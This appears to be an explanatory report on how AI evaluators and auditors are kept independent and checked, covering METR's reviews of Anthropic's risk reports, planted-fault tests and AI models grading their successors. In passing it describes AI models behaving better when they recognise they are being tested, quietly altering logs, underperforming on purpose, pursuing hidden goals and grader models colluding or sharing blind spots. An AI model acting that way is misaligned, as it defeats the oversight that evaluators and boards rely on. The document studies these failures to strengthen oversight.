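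An in-house reviewer could have caught these faults before anyone used the systems, since a bias check requires no special legal power, only someone with the time and a reason to do it. In 2024 the same audit office surveyed Dutch central government bodies and found that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they were using or trying out. The 2022 audit may have improved the nine algorithms it covered, but it had evidently not made risk assessment routine across the government.

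American inspectors general have found similar gaps. In January 2025 the Homeland Security inspector general's office reported that the department had issued guidance and appointed a chief AI officer but needed to do more to ensure it used AI appropriately. The department's 2026 directive gave that officer more freedom to waive the rules, so the audit doesn't seem to have led to tighter control over waivers.

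In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks of generative AI chat tools in patient care. Clinicians were already using the tools, and the office issued the warning before finishing its review. Warning early is a sensible way for an outside auditor to make up for a late start, because waiting another year for a more thorough report would expose many more patients to the tools.

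In-house and outside evaluators tend to catch different problems, and at different times. The agency's reviewer is well placed to stop a single flawed system before it affects anyone, but has little protection and no public audience. Auditors from outside the program are better placed to notice that an agency has no process at all, which its own staff may be reluctant to put in writing. Neither can usually switch a system off. GAO made 13 recommendations on Pentagon test policy in December 2025, and according to Warren's letter, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by the following August.

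Late audits also depend on records made at the start. If an agency never recorded how accurate its old process was, an auditor can't show that the AI is less accurate. The impact assessment could be as valuable to a later auditor as to the official who signs it, if the agency keeps the original and the reviewer's comments.

### Models the agency cannot inspect

When an agency buys AI as an online service, it often can't see the model, the training data or the changes the vendor makes. OMB permits the agency to test such a system by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving test data to the vendor and receiving the results.

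The second method is much weaker because the vendor tests its own product and gets a copy of the questions. OMB separately encourages agencies to ensure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data, but an agency that has handed over its test can do little to check. The agency should keep at least one set of cases that the vendor never receives in advance, as the Pentagon's testers do, and forbid the vendor to store or learn from them when the agency runs the test.

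Withheld cases also help an agency notice when the vendor changes the model. Suppose a system that sorts benefit claims makes errors in 4% of cases when the agency approves it, and an update raises this to 7%. If the agency runs 500 fresh cases with known answers each month, it should expect about 20 errors before the update and 35 after it. An agency that investigates whenever it sees 29 or more errors would notice the change in the first month about 87% of the time, and would have a false alarm in about 3% of months with no change. The agency needs no access to the model, but it does need staff to prepare the cases.

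Such a test can't show why the errors increased or whether they fall mainly on one group that is rare in the sample. To find that out, the agency needs rights in its contract. OMB requires agencies' AI contracts to let the agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, according to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. In the autumn of 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued a long-awaited contract clause for AI. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier plans were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

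An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Once thousands of employees rely on a product, replacing it may take years, and a reviewer who finds a serious fault will be under pressure to call it tolerable. The reviewer should therefore see the draft contract as well as the finished system, and be able to object if the contract doesn't provide for notice of model changes or access to error logs.

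Agencies can also become dependent on each other. OMB wants them to share models and assessments, which saves money and spreads good work. But Bowman warns that a model reviewed for one mission may end up being used for another with entirely different privacy and civil rights issues. For example, a translation tool that passed its tests on tourist information could do serious harm in an asylum interview. The second agency should therefore reuse the technical results but have its own reviewer examine the new use.

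## Outside reviewers and checks on the evaluator

A lenient evaluator and a careful one can have the same record for years, because both pass safe models. The difference appears when a model is dangerous, and by then customers may be using it. Job security protects poor evaluators as well as good ones, so someone has to test the evaluator.

### How inspectors general check each other

US inspectors general rely mainly on one another for outside review. GAO's standards require these peer reviews at least every three years. Reviewers examine an audit office's quality controls and rate the office as pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. They know the work well, but each will later face a review by a colleague. They also look mostly at whether the office followed proper procedures, so an office that avoids examining its agency's worst problem can still pass.

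Complaints about inspectors general and their senior staff go to an Integrity Committee within CIGIE, the council of inspectors general. Most of the committee's members are inspectors general themselves. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) describes serious weaknesses in the committee's work. Between October 2020 and March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, sent 460 forward for review and completed 15 investigations. Many of the complaints were probably baseless, but one program manager alone decided which were frivolous. The committee's standards required a lawyer to check those decisions, but the chair dropped that check in 2021 without changing the standards.

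GAO examined five of the investigations, which took between 427 and 1,246 days, although the law allows 150 days for each. The committee borrows investigators from inspectors general's offices, and officials said few offices were willing to lend them. The committee was supposed to follow the investigations through monthly updates, but 37 of 90 were missing. It also relied on peer reviews to catch poor investigations. The offices had agreed to notify the committee if a peer review selected one of its cases, but the committee had never received a notice.

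In four of the five cases, the committee and its investigators reached different conclusions. Twice the committee rejected an allegation that the investigators had upheld, and its final report did not explain the disagreement. The officials who had to decide on discipline couldn't tell whether the committee was right. The committee's lawyer told GAO that the committee had recently decided to stop investigators from stating whether an allegation was substantiated, which would hide such disagreements. GAO selected the five cases by judgment, so they may not be typical. The council agreed to GAO's recommendations, including fuller explanations.

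A lab can't wait 427 days to learn whether its head of evaluation hid a result. It would need an outside investigator on call and a deadline measured in weeks. If the board overrules the investigator, it should keep the investigator's conclusions on file with its own reasons for overruling them.

### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's scaling policy provides for outside reviewers to assess its Risk Reports and publish their comments. The reviewers judge whether a report contains enough information and sound reasoning, say where they disagree, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. They see nearly everything Anthropic removes from the public version, so they can also judge whether the redactions are fair.

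Anthropic looks for reviewers who know how safety tests can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. It rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too friendly to Anthropic, but it has no stated power to appoint a replacement.

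Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's size, but can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The rules on when a review must happen are weaker. A full review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redacts information that matters for judging the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions meet this second condition, which makes it hard to avoid. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can also request a review, but it had not done so when the August 2026 Risk Report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

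Even a compulsory review may come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the two executives have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

### What METR disputed

Anthropic has arranged outside reviews before it was required to. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that two Claude models posed little risk of sabotage. It later accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found significant gaps in the evidence.

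METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, objects mainly that Opus 4.6 might have recognized that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, so the review improved the report even though it didn't change the conclusion.

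A second review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was almost zero.

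Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Five employees had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR (2026) found that the reported result counted one missing response as a "no". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

An evaluator can drift toward a convenient answer this way without hiding anything. Following up only on alarming answers has much the same effect as repeating only failed tests. Anthropic had disclosed the follow-ups in the model's system card, but it told METR about the missing response in private correspondence.

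METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on customers having used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. This record of customer use did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

The sharpest disagreement came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such disputes matter most when crossing a threshold triggers extra checks, because the company then has a reason to interpret the evidence narrowly.

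The terms of the reviews changed during the year, as the table shows. The October review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| Review published in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage | The unredacted report, an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto |
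| May, on automated research | The report, an internal review, and details of the survey and other monitoring | Could redact or veto |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could redact or veto |
| November, on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, but even an unused veto can influence reviewers who want their work published. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

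A reviewer who checks a company's own argument starts from the questions the company chose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An independent assessment takes more work, but it makes it easier to notice a danger that the company left out.

### Who pays reviewers and who lets them in

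METR took no payment for its August 2026 investigation at OpenAI, but it needed the company's permission, data and computing power. A reviewer funded by donors avoids the pressure of depending on a client's fees, but still has little to review if the labs stop cooperating. There is also no settled way to pay for this work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, lists sustainable funding among the unsolved problems.

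A common fund could pay reviewers instead of the lab under review, as the pool in Gujarat did for pollution auditors. Someone other than the lab would also have to choose the reviewer. But the Forum notes that few organizations can do these reviews well, so assigning reviewers at random may not be practical yet.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also said that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may find these conditions harder to meet than METR does, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

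Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a real check because it had too few staff and was socially too close to the labs. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's conflict rules cover family and shared homes but not friendships or shared offices.

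Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR's November review suggests that close access had not silenced METR, though one review can't show how METR will behave after several years inside the company. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting METR publish the reason if Anthropic ends that access early.

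### European rules and industry practice

In Europe, developers of the most capable models can commit to using outside evaluators by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this commitment, and Meta is not on the list.

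Under the code, outside evaluators must not be controlled by the developer or depend on it for money, operations or management. The developer must give them suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, and the suggested minimum is 20 business days for most tests. The developer may not store or study their test questions and results without permission, which makes it harder to train a later model to pass the tests.

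According to Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The think tank interface had proposed exempting developers only if a similar four-week search failed, so that new evaluation firms could count on having customers.

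The exemption for comparable models is the riskier of the two. It requires the new model to score no higher than the old one on suitable tests and to have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A much more capable model would fail the first condition. But an update can make a model more deceptive without making it more capable. The exemption then depends on whether the developer's own staff noticed the change, so it relies most on the internal evaluator when that evaluator may be at fault.

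The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessors' work into three kinds: confirming the company's tests by repeating them or checking the reasoning, trying their own methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. An outside biologist can usefully help design a company's test, but the company can't then present that help as an independent check of the test.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they consider most useful. A lab with a weak evaluator could therefore request assessments only where it expects favorable results. The Forum suggests repeating evaluations whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible, but someone outside the evaluation team should choose which results qualify.

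### Testing with planted faults

Reviewers who read a report can find weak arguments, but they may not learn how many failures the evaluator missed. A planted-fault test measures this more directly. An internal auditor hides known failures in the material the evaluator examines and counts how many the evaluator reports. The failures might be transcripts in which a model quietly alters a log, or a version of the model trained to underperform on certain tasks.

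If the evaluator finds 14 of 20 planted failures, its measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The evaluator could plausibly be missing anywhere from about one in eight such failures to more than half. If it finds 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%.

Small tests are also poor at showing that an evaluator has begun to miss more faults. Suppose it found 17 of 20 planted faults last year and 14 of 20 this year. Even if its true detection rate had stayed at 78%, a drop of at least three would happen by chance about one time in six. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 85% to 70%, the auditor would need about 120 planted faults each year.

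The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the same evaluator found seven real faults at a 70% detection rate, there were probably about ten in total, so it missed about three. Across the interval for the detection rate, the total could be anywhere from eight to 15. This estimate works only if the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones, and real ones may be much subtler.

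In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. An evaluator can therefore do poorly on such a test because it lacks access rather than skill.

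An evaluator that flagged everything would find all 20 planted faults, so the auditor must include clean cases too. Neither the evaluator nor the deployer should know which cases are planted. The auditor should reveal them before the release decision, or the board may delay a sound model because of a planted fault.

Planted faults can also discourage an evaluator from hiding real ones. If a fifth of the serious faults it comes across are planted, hiding one carries up to a 20% risk of exposure, the rate that deterred silence in the collusion model's worked example. But the auditor would need the evaluator's working records to tell whether it hid a fault or simply missed it.

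Planting faults can't show how well an evaluator finds dangers that nobody has thought to plant, or whether the safety standard is strict enough. An evaluator that can tell planted faults from real ones may also report the planted ones faithfully but go easy on a real one, so the auditor has to keep making the planted faults more realistic.

### When AI models do the grading

Labs use AI models as graders because people can't read all the records that tests produce. For example, Anthropic had a model scan its training tasks for anything that might reward seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that Anthropic staff had then checked that those tasks looked no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

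When a lab's model grades its successor, the two may share blind spots because they often learn from similar data and the same researchers decide what counts as good behavior. If both models treat a misleading excuse as reasonable, the grader will pass it no matter how many times the lab repeats the test.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges preferred models trained on text that the judge or a related model had written. A model grading its successor is a similar case, because labs often train new models partly on the output of older ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

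These results support using a grader from another developer, but they don't show that it will be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Models from the same provider tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer graders make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be the ones they share.

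Suppose a lab's own grader misses 100 of 1,000 deceptive transcripts, and a second grader has the same 10% miss rate. If their errors were unrelated, only about ten transcripts would get past both. If the second grader misses half of what the first one misses, 50 get past both. The second grader still helps, but far less than it would if the errors were unrelated.

In its March review, METR recommended using several different models for important checks, ideally with people verifying the results, to lower the risk that the models collude or that one of them overlooks a problem. A lab that doesn't want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor could run another developer's downloadable model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable than the lab's.

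The lab can measure the overlap by giving both graders the same 1,000 planted transcripts and counting how many both miss. This is much cheaper than a test of the same size with human evaluators. People should then read a random sample of the real transcripts that both graders passed, because a shared blind spot would show up there.

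## Does formal independence lead to better results?

People who argue for protecting evaluators assume that protection leads to better results, such as less corruption or safer products. National audit offices offer a broad test of this assumption, because nearly every country has one and their legal independence varies widely.

Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, compared audit offices in up to 40 countries. They tested whether an office's independence, mandate, implementation record or organizational model affected fiscal policy, government effectiveness and corruption, or productivity. They found no clear effect, except that perceived corruption was higher in countries that follow the court model, in which the audit office is a tribunal that can judge officials' accounts, as in France.

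The exception is only weak evidence against formal protection, even though members of audit courts often have the same job security as judges. Countries usually inherited the court model along with much else in their legal systems, so something other than the audit office may explain the difference. The result could also be due to chance, since in 20 independent tests of features that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. *Public sector audit* (2019), a review of the research, also rates the court model as not very effective, and the Anglo-American and Nordic offices as relatively effective.

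### How to read the null result

Forty countries are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. If independence explained 9% of the variation between countries in some outcome (a correlation of 0.3), a simple comparison of 40 countries would miss the effect slightly more than half the time. A sample of this size is better at ruling out a very large effect.

Blume and Voigt expected this objection and argued in an earlier version of the paper, *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2007), that more data would probably not change the result. Their two surveys, from the early 1990s and 2003, covered different sets of countries, and most of their estimates were far from statistically significant. They concluded that the structure of audit offices could be "completely superfluous" to their effectiveness.

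The argument has some force, but it assumes that the surveys measured independence well. If they recorded legal protections that officials ignore, adding another 40 countries would repeat the error. A country whose finance ministry quietly underfunds the auditors could score as well as one whose ministry doesn't interfere with them.

Countries also don't adopt rules at random, which can hide a rule's effect. Suppose strong legal protection cuts the share of public money that a government wastes by two percentage points. Countries that waste 10% adopt it after a scandal and fall to 8%, while countries that always wasted 8% see no need for it. A researcher who compares the two groups will find no difference, even though the protection reduced waste.

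The outcomes also have many causes besides auditing. A country's productivity depends on its schools and industries, for example, so even an excellent audit office would barely affect it. Earlier audits reduced corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8%, an improvement that would be easy to miss when comparing whole countries.

### Independence in practice

For a 2026 study, the OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices around the world, asked 50 of these offices what helps or hinders their independence. Informal factors, such as political habits and relationships with other institutions, made up 58% of the factors that the offices said strengthened their independence and 43% of those that undermined it. Legal factors therefore made up a larger share of the undermining factors than of the strengthening ones. Although a bad law can restrict auditors,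 a good one apparently depends on people choosing to respect it.

The study also cites IDI's 2023 survey of 166 offices. Fewer than half had full access to the information they needed, down from 70% in 2017, and 74% had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry. Offices published, on average, 69% of their reports in 2023, down from 77% in 2020. Measures of legal independence that miss such changes could easily show no effect on government performance.

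These figures come largely from the offices' own answers, and the OECD and IDI acknowledge that their study relies mainly on perceptions. They studied what shapes independence, not whether it reduces waste or fraud. After its 2020 survey, IDI tried to relate its survey data to wider trends such as democracy and civil liberties, but IDI's *Institutional Capacities* reports that the sample size and the nature of the data made it hard to establish cause and effect.

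According to the study, an office with a good reputation is harder to attack, because interfering with it hurts politicians more politically. Good work can therefore lead to independence, as well as result from it, so a correlation between the two would not show which came first.

Gustavson and Sundström (2018), in *Organizing the Audit Society*, reached a more encouraging result than Blume and Voigt. They surveyed experts on more than 100 countries and found less public corruption where auditing was better. They defined good auditing as independent, professional and carried out on behalf of the people. Experts probably know things about daily practice that a legal questionnaire would miss, but an expert who thinks a country is clean may also assume that its auditors are good. Because the measure combines all three qualities, it also doesn't show how much independence contributes on its own.

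A larger set of studies hasn't settled the question. Mustapha (2026), in *Supreme Audit Institutions and their Contribution to Economic Development*, reviewed 105 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and concluded that effective audit offices are associated with better fiscal outcomes and stronger governance. But 67% of the studies used secondary data, 53% used qualitative analysis, and 55 had no explicit theory. The conclusion is also about effective offices, and an office can be independent without being effective.

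### Internal audit and misconduct in companies

Companies resemble AI labs more than governments do, and researchers can compare many more of them. In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) combined six features of internal audit into one score, then looked for two signs that managers were manipulating reported profits. The first was unusual accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. The second was just meeting or narrowly beating analysts' forecasts, a pattern similar to the cluster of pollution readings just under the legal limit in Gujarat. Companies with higher internal audit scores showed less of both.

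The most detailed evidence on actual misconduct comes from Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*. Ege used a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors to score internal audit at 617 US companies between 2000 and 2009, with 1,398 yearly observations in all. A company earned up to six points, one each for:

- above-median experience among its auditors
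- an above-median share of auditors with professional certificates
- above-median training hours
- not using internal audit as a training ground for managers
- having internal audit report to the board's audit committee
- spending more on internal audit than the industry average, relative to sales.

Ege then checked which companies later faced government action for fraud, bribery or other deliberate misconduct, or settled a shareholder lawsuit over it. Misconduct affected 9.9% of the yearly observations. Ege calculated that a company whose score was one standard deviation above average was about 2.3 percentage points, or roughly a quarter, less likely to have misconduct. For a company that was average in every other respect, the drop was 0.5 percentage points from a base of 1.6%. These estimates account for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor.

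When Ege split the score into competence and objectivity, only competence was clearly linked to misconduct. Of the individual features, the share of auditors with professional certificates had the clearest link. Companies responded to exposed misconduct by hiring more experienced and better-certified auditors, but there was no detectable change in objectivity.

This result is weak evidence against structural independence because the objectivity measure was poor. The measure depended mostly on the audit department's budget and on whether the department formally reported to the audit committee. The department did so in 87% of observations, and in more than 90% from 2004 onward, which left few companies for comparison. The formal reporting line also may not show whom the chief auditor actually reports to. Ege quotes a member of one company's audit committee as saying of its chief auditor, "In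 reality, he reports to the CEO."

Ege couldn't establish that better auditors caused the drop in misconduct, because well-governed companies may hire both good auditors and honest managers. To separate these explanations, Ege looked for something that affects audit quality but has no other connection to misconduct. Ege tried the industry's average audit quality and a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, but neither gave usable results.

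Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, measured independence more realistically by asking 189 chief internal auditors at large US companies whether the audit committee or management had more influence over the auditors' work. They measured competence by the audit staff's average hourly cost. Competence and independence improved financial reporting only when a company had both. In earlier research, 96% of chief internal auditors said they reported to the audit committee, so Abbott and colleagues warn that the formal reporting line may be "ceremonial".

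Ege tested for the same combined effect and didn't find it, perhaps because the study measured objectivity less well. The choice of companies can also affect a study's result. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, at first linked better internal audit to more unusual accruals. The link reversed once the researchers left out companies with political connections or outsourced auditors.

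Abbott and colleagues' result makes sense if a fault reaches the board only when an evaluator finds it and reports it. Suppose a skilled AI evaluation team finds 80% of serious faults but softens half of what it finds, so 40% reach the board intact. If better protection raises honest reporting to 90%, that share rises to 72%. For a weak team that finds only 20% of faults, the same reform raises the share from 10% to 18%. The skilled team's gain of 32 percentage points is four times the weak team's, so a lab that cuts its evaluators' training to pay for an elaborate reporting structure could be worse off.

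### What counts as success for an AI evaluator

Organizations tend to measure what is easy to count. Kempf and Cabrera counted inspectors general's audits and investigations, but an AI evaluator can produce more reports by splitting one into three. The number of delayed releases is also a poor measure, because an evaluator that raises many false alarms will delay many releases, while one that gets problems fixed during training may delay none. Even the number of faults found is ambiguous, since developers who expect a careful test may fix their worst mistakes beforehand.

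Ege's approach suggests a better measure because it judges auditors by misconduct that someone else later exposed. A lab could similarly count the serious hazards that its evaluator found before release and another team later confirmed. The confirming team would need a copy of the model saved before any repair, since a hazard that the developers fix will never appear in use. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, so data from customers will never show how often it would have deceived them. The lab could reduce bias in the confirming team by mixing cases the evaluator had flagged with cases it had cleared, without saying which were which.

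Suppose an evaluator raises 20 alarms in a year and the second team confirms 12. Customers and outside researchers later find four serious hazards that the evaluator missed. The evaluator caught 12 of the 16 known hazards, or 75%, and 60% of its alarms were correct. The board needs both figures, because an evaluator could raise its catch rate by flagging everything, or raise the share of correct alarms by reporting only the obvious cases.

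With so few hazards, the 75% is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 93%). The lab would have to combine data from several years, or pool its results with other labs that use the same definition of a serious hazard. Recent releases will also look too good, because some hazards take time to emerge. Ege had the same problem with the last years of the sample, since government investigations often take years. A lab could count only the hazards that emerge within six months of each release, and publish a corrected figure later.

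The evaluator could also forecast. Before each release, it would state the probability that a particular kind of incident will occur within six months, given the planned safeguards. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the evaluator gave to incident i, and oᵢ is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If two of ten possible incidents happen, an evaluator that gave each a 20% chance scores 0.16. One that gave each a 0% chance scores 0.20, and one that gave each a 60% chance scores 0.32. The score penalizes both underestimating and overestimating risk, though it can't cover releases the lab cancels.

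None of these figures distinguishes a captured evaluator from an incompetent one, since both miss faults. A lab could tell them apart by planting the same faults in minor updates and major launches. An incompetent evaluator should miss about the same share in both. If an evaluator misses 10% in minor updates but 25% in major launches, launch pressure is probably affecting its work, either through deadlines or through a wish to please. Giving the evaluator more time on some major launches would help show which.

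| Measure | What the board learns from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known serious hazards caught before release | How much gets past the evaluator | Hazards that nobody has found are missing from the total |
| Share of alarms that a second team confirms | How often the evaluator is wrong to object | Rewards reporting only obvious cases |
| Brier score | Whether the evaluator exaggerates or plays down risks | Needs many forecasts, and an outcome for each |
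| Difference in planted faults missed in major and minor releases | Whether commercial pressure affects the evaluator | The evaluator may recognize planted faults |
| Share of confirmed hazards repaired before release | Whether the evaluator has influence | Also depends on how hard the repair is |

Labs could use these measures to test whether structural independence improves results, which the studies of audit offices and companies could not do cleanly. A lab, or several together, could run a randomized trial on minor releases, as the researchers in Gujarat did with plants. For releases chosen by lottery, the evaluators would have a protected budget and report directly to the board, and for the rest they would work under the usual arrangement. The lab would then compare the share of planted faults that reached the board under each arrangement. As with yearly planted-fault tests, it would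 need about 120 faults per arrangement, and more if a few testers handled most of them. The trial would not reproduce the pressure of a major launch, but it would cost little and put few customers at risk, because the lab would remove the planted faults before release.
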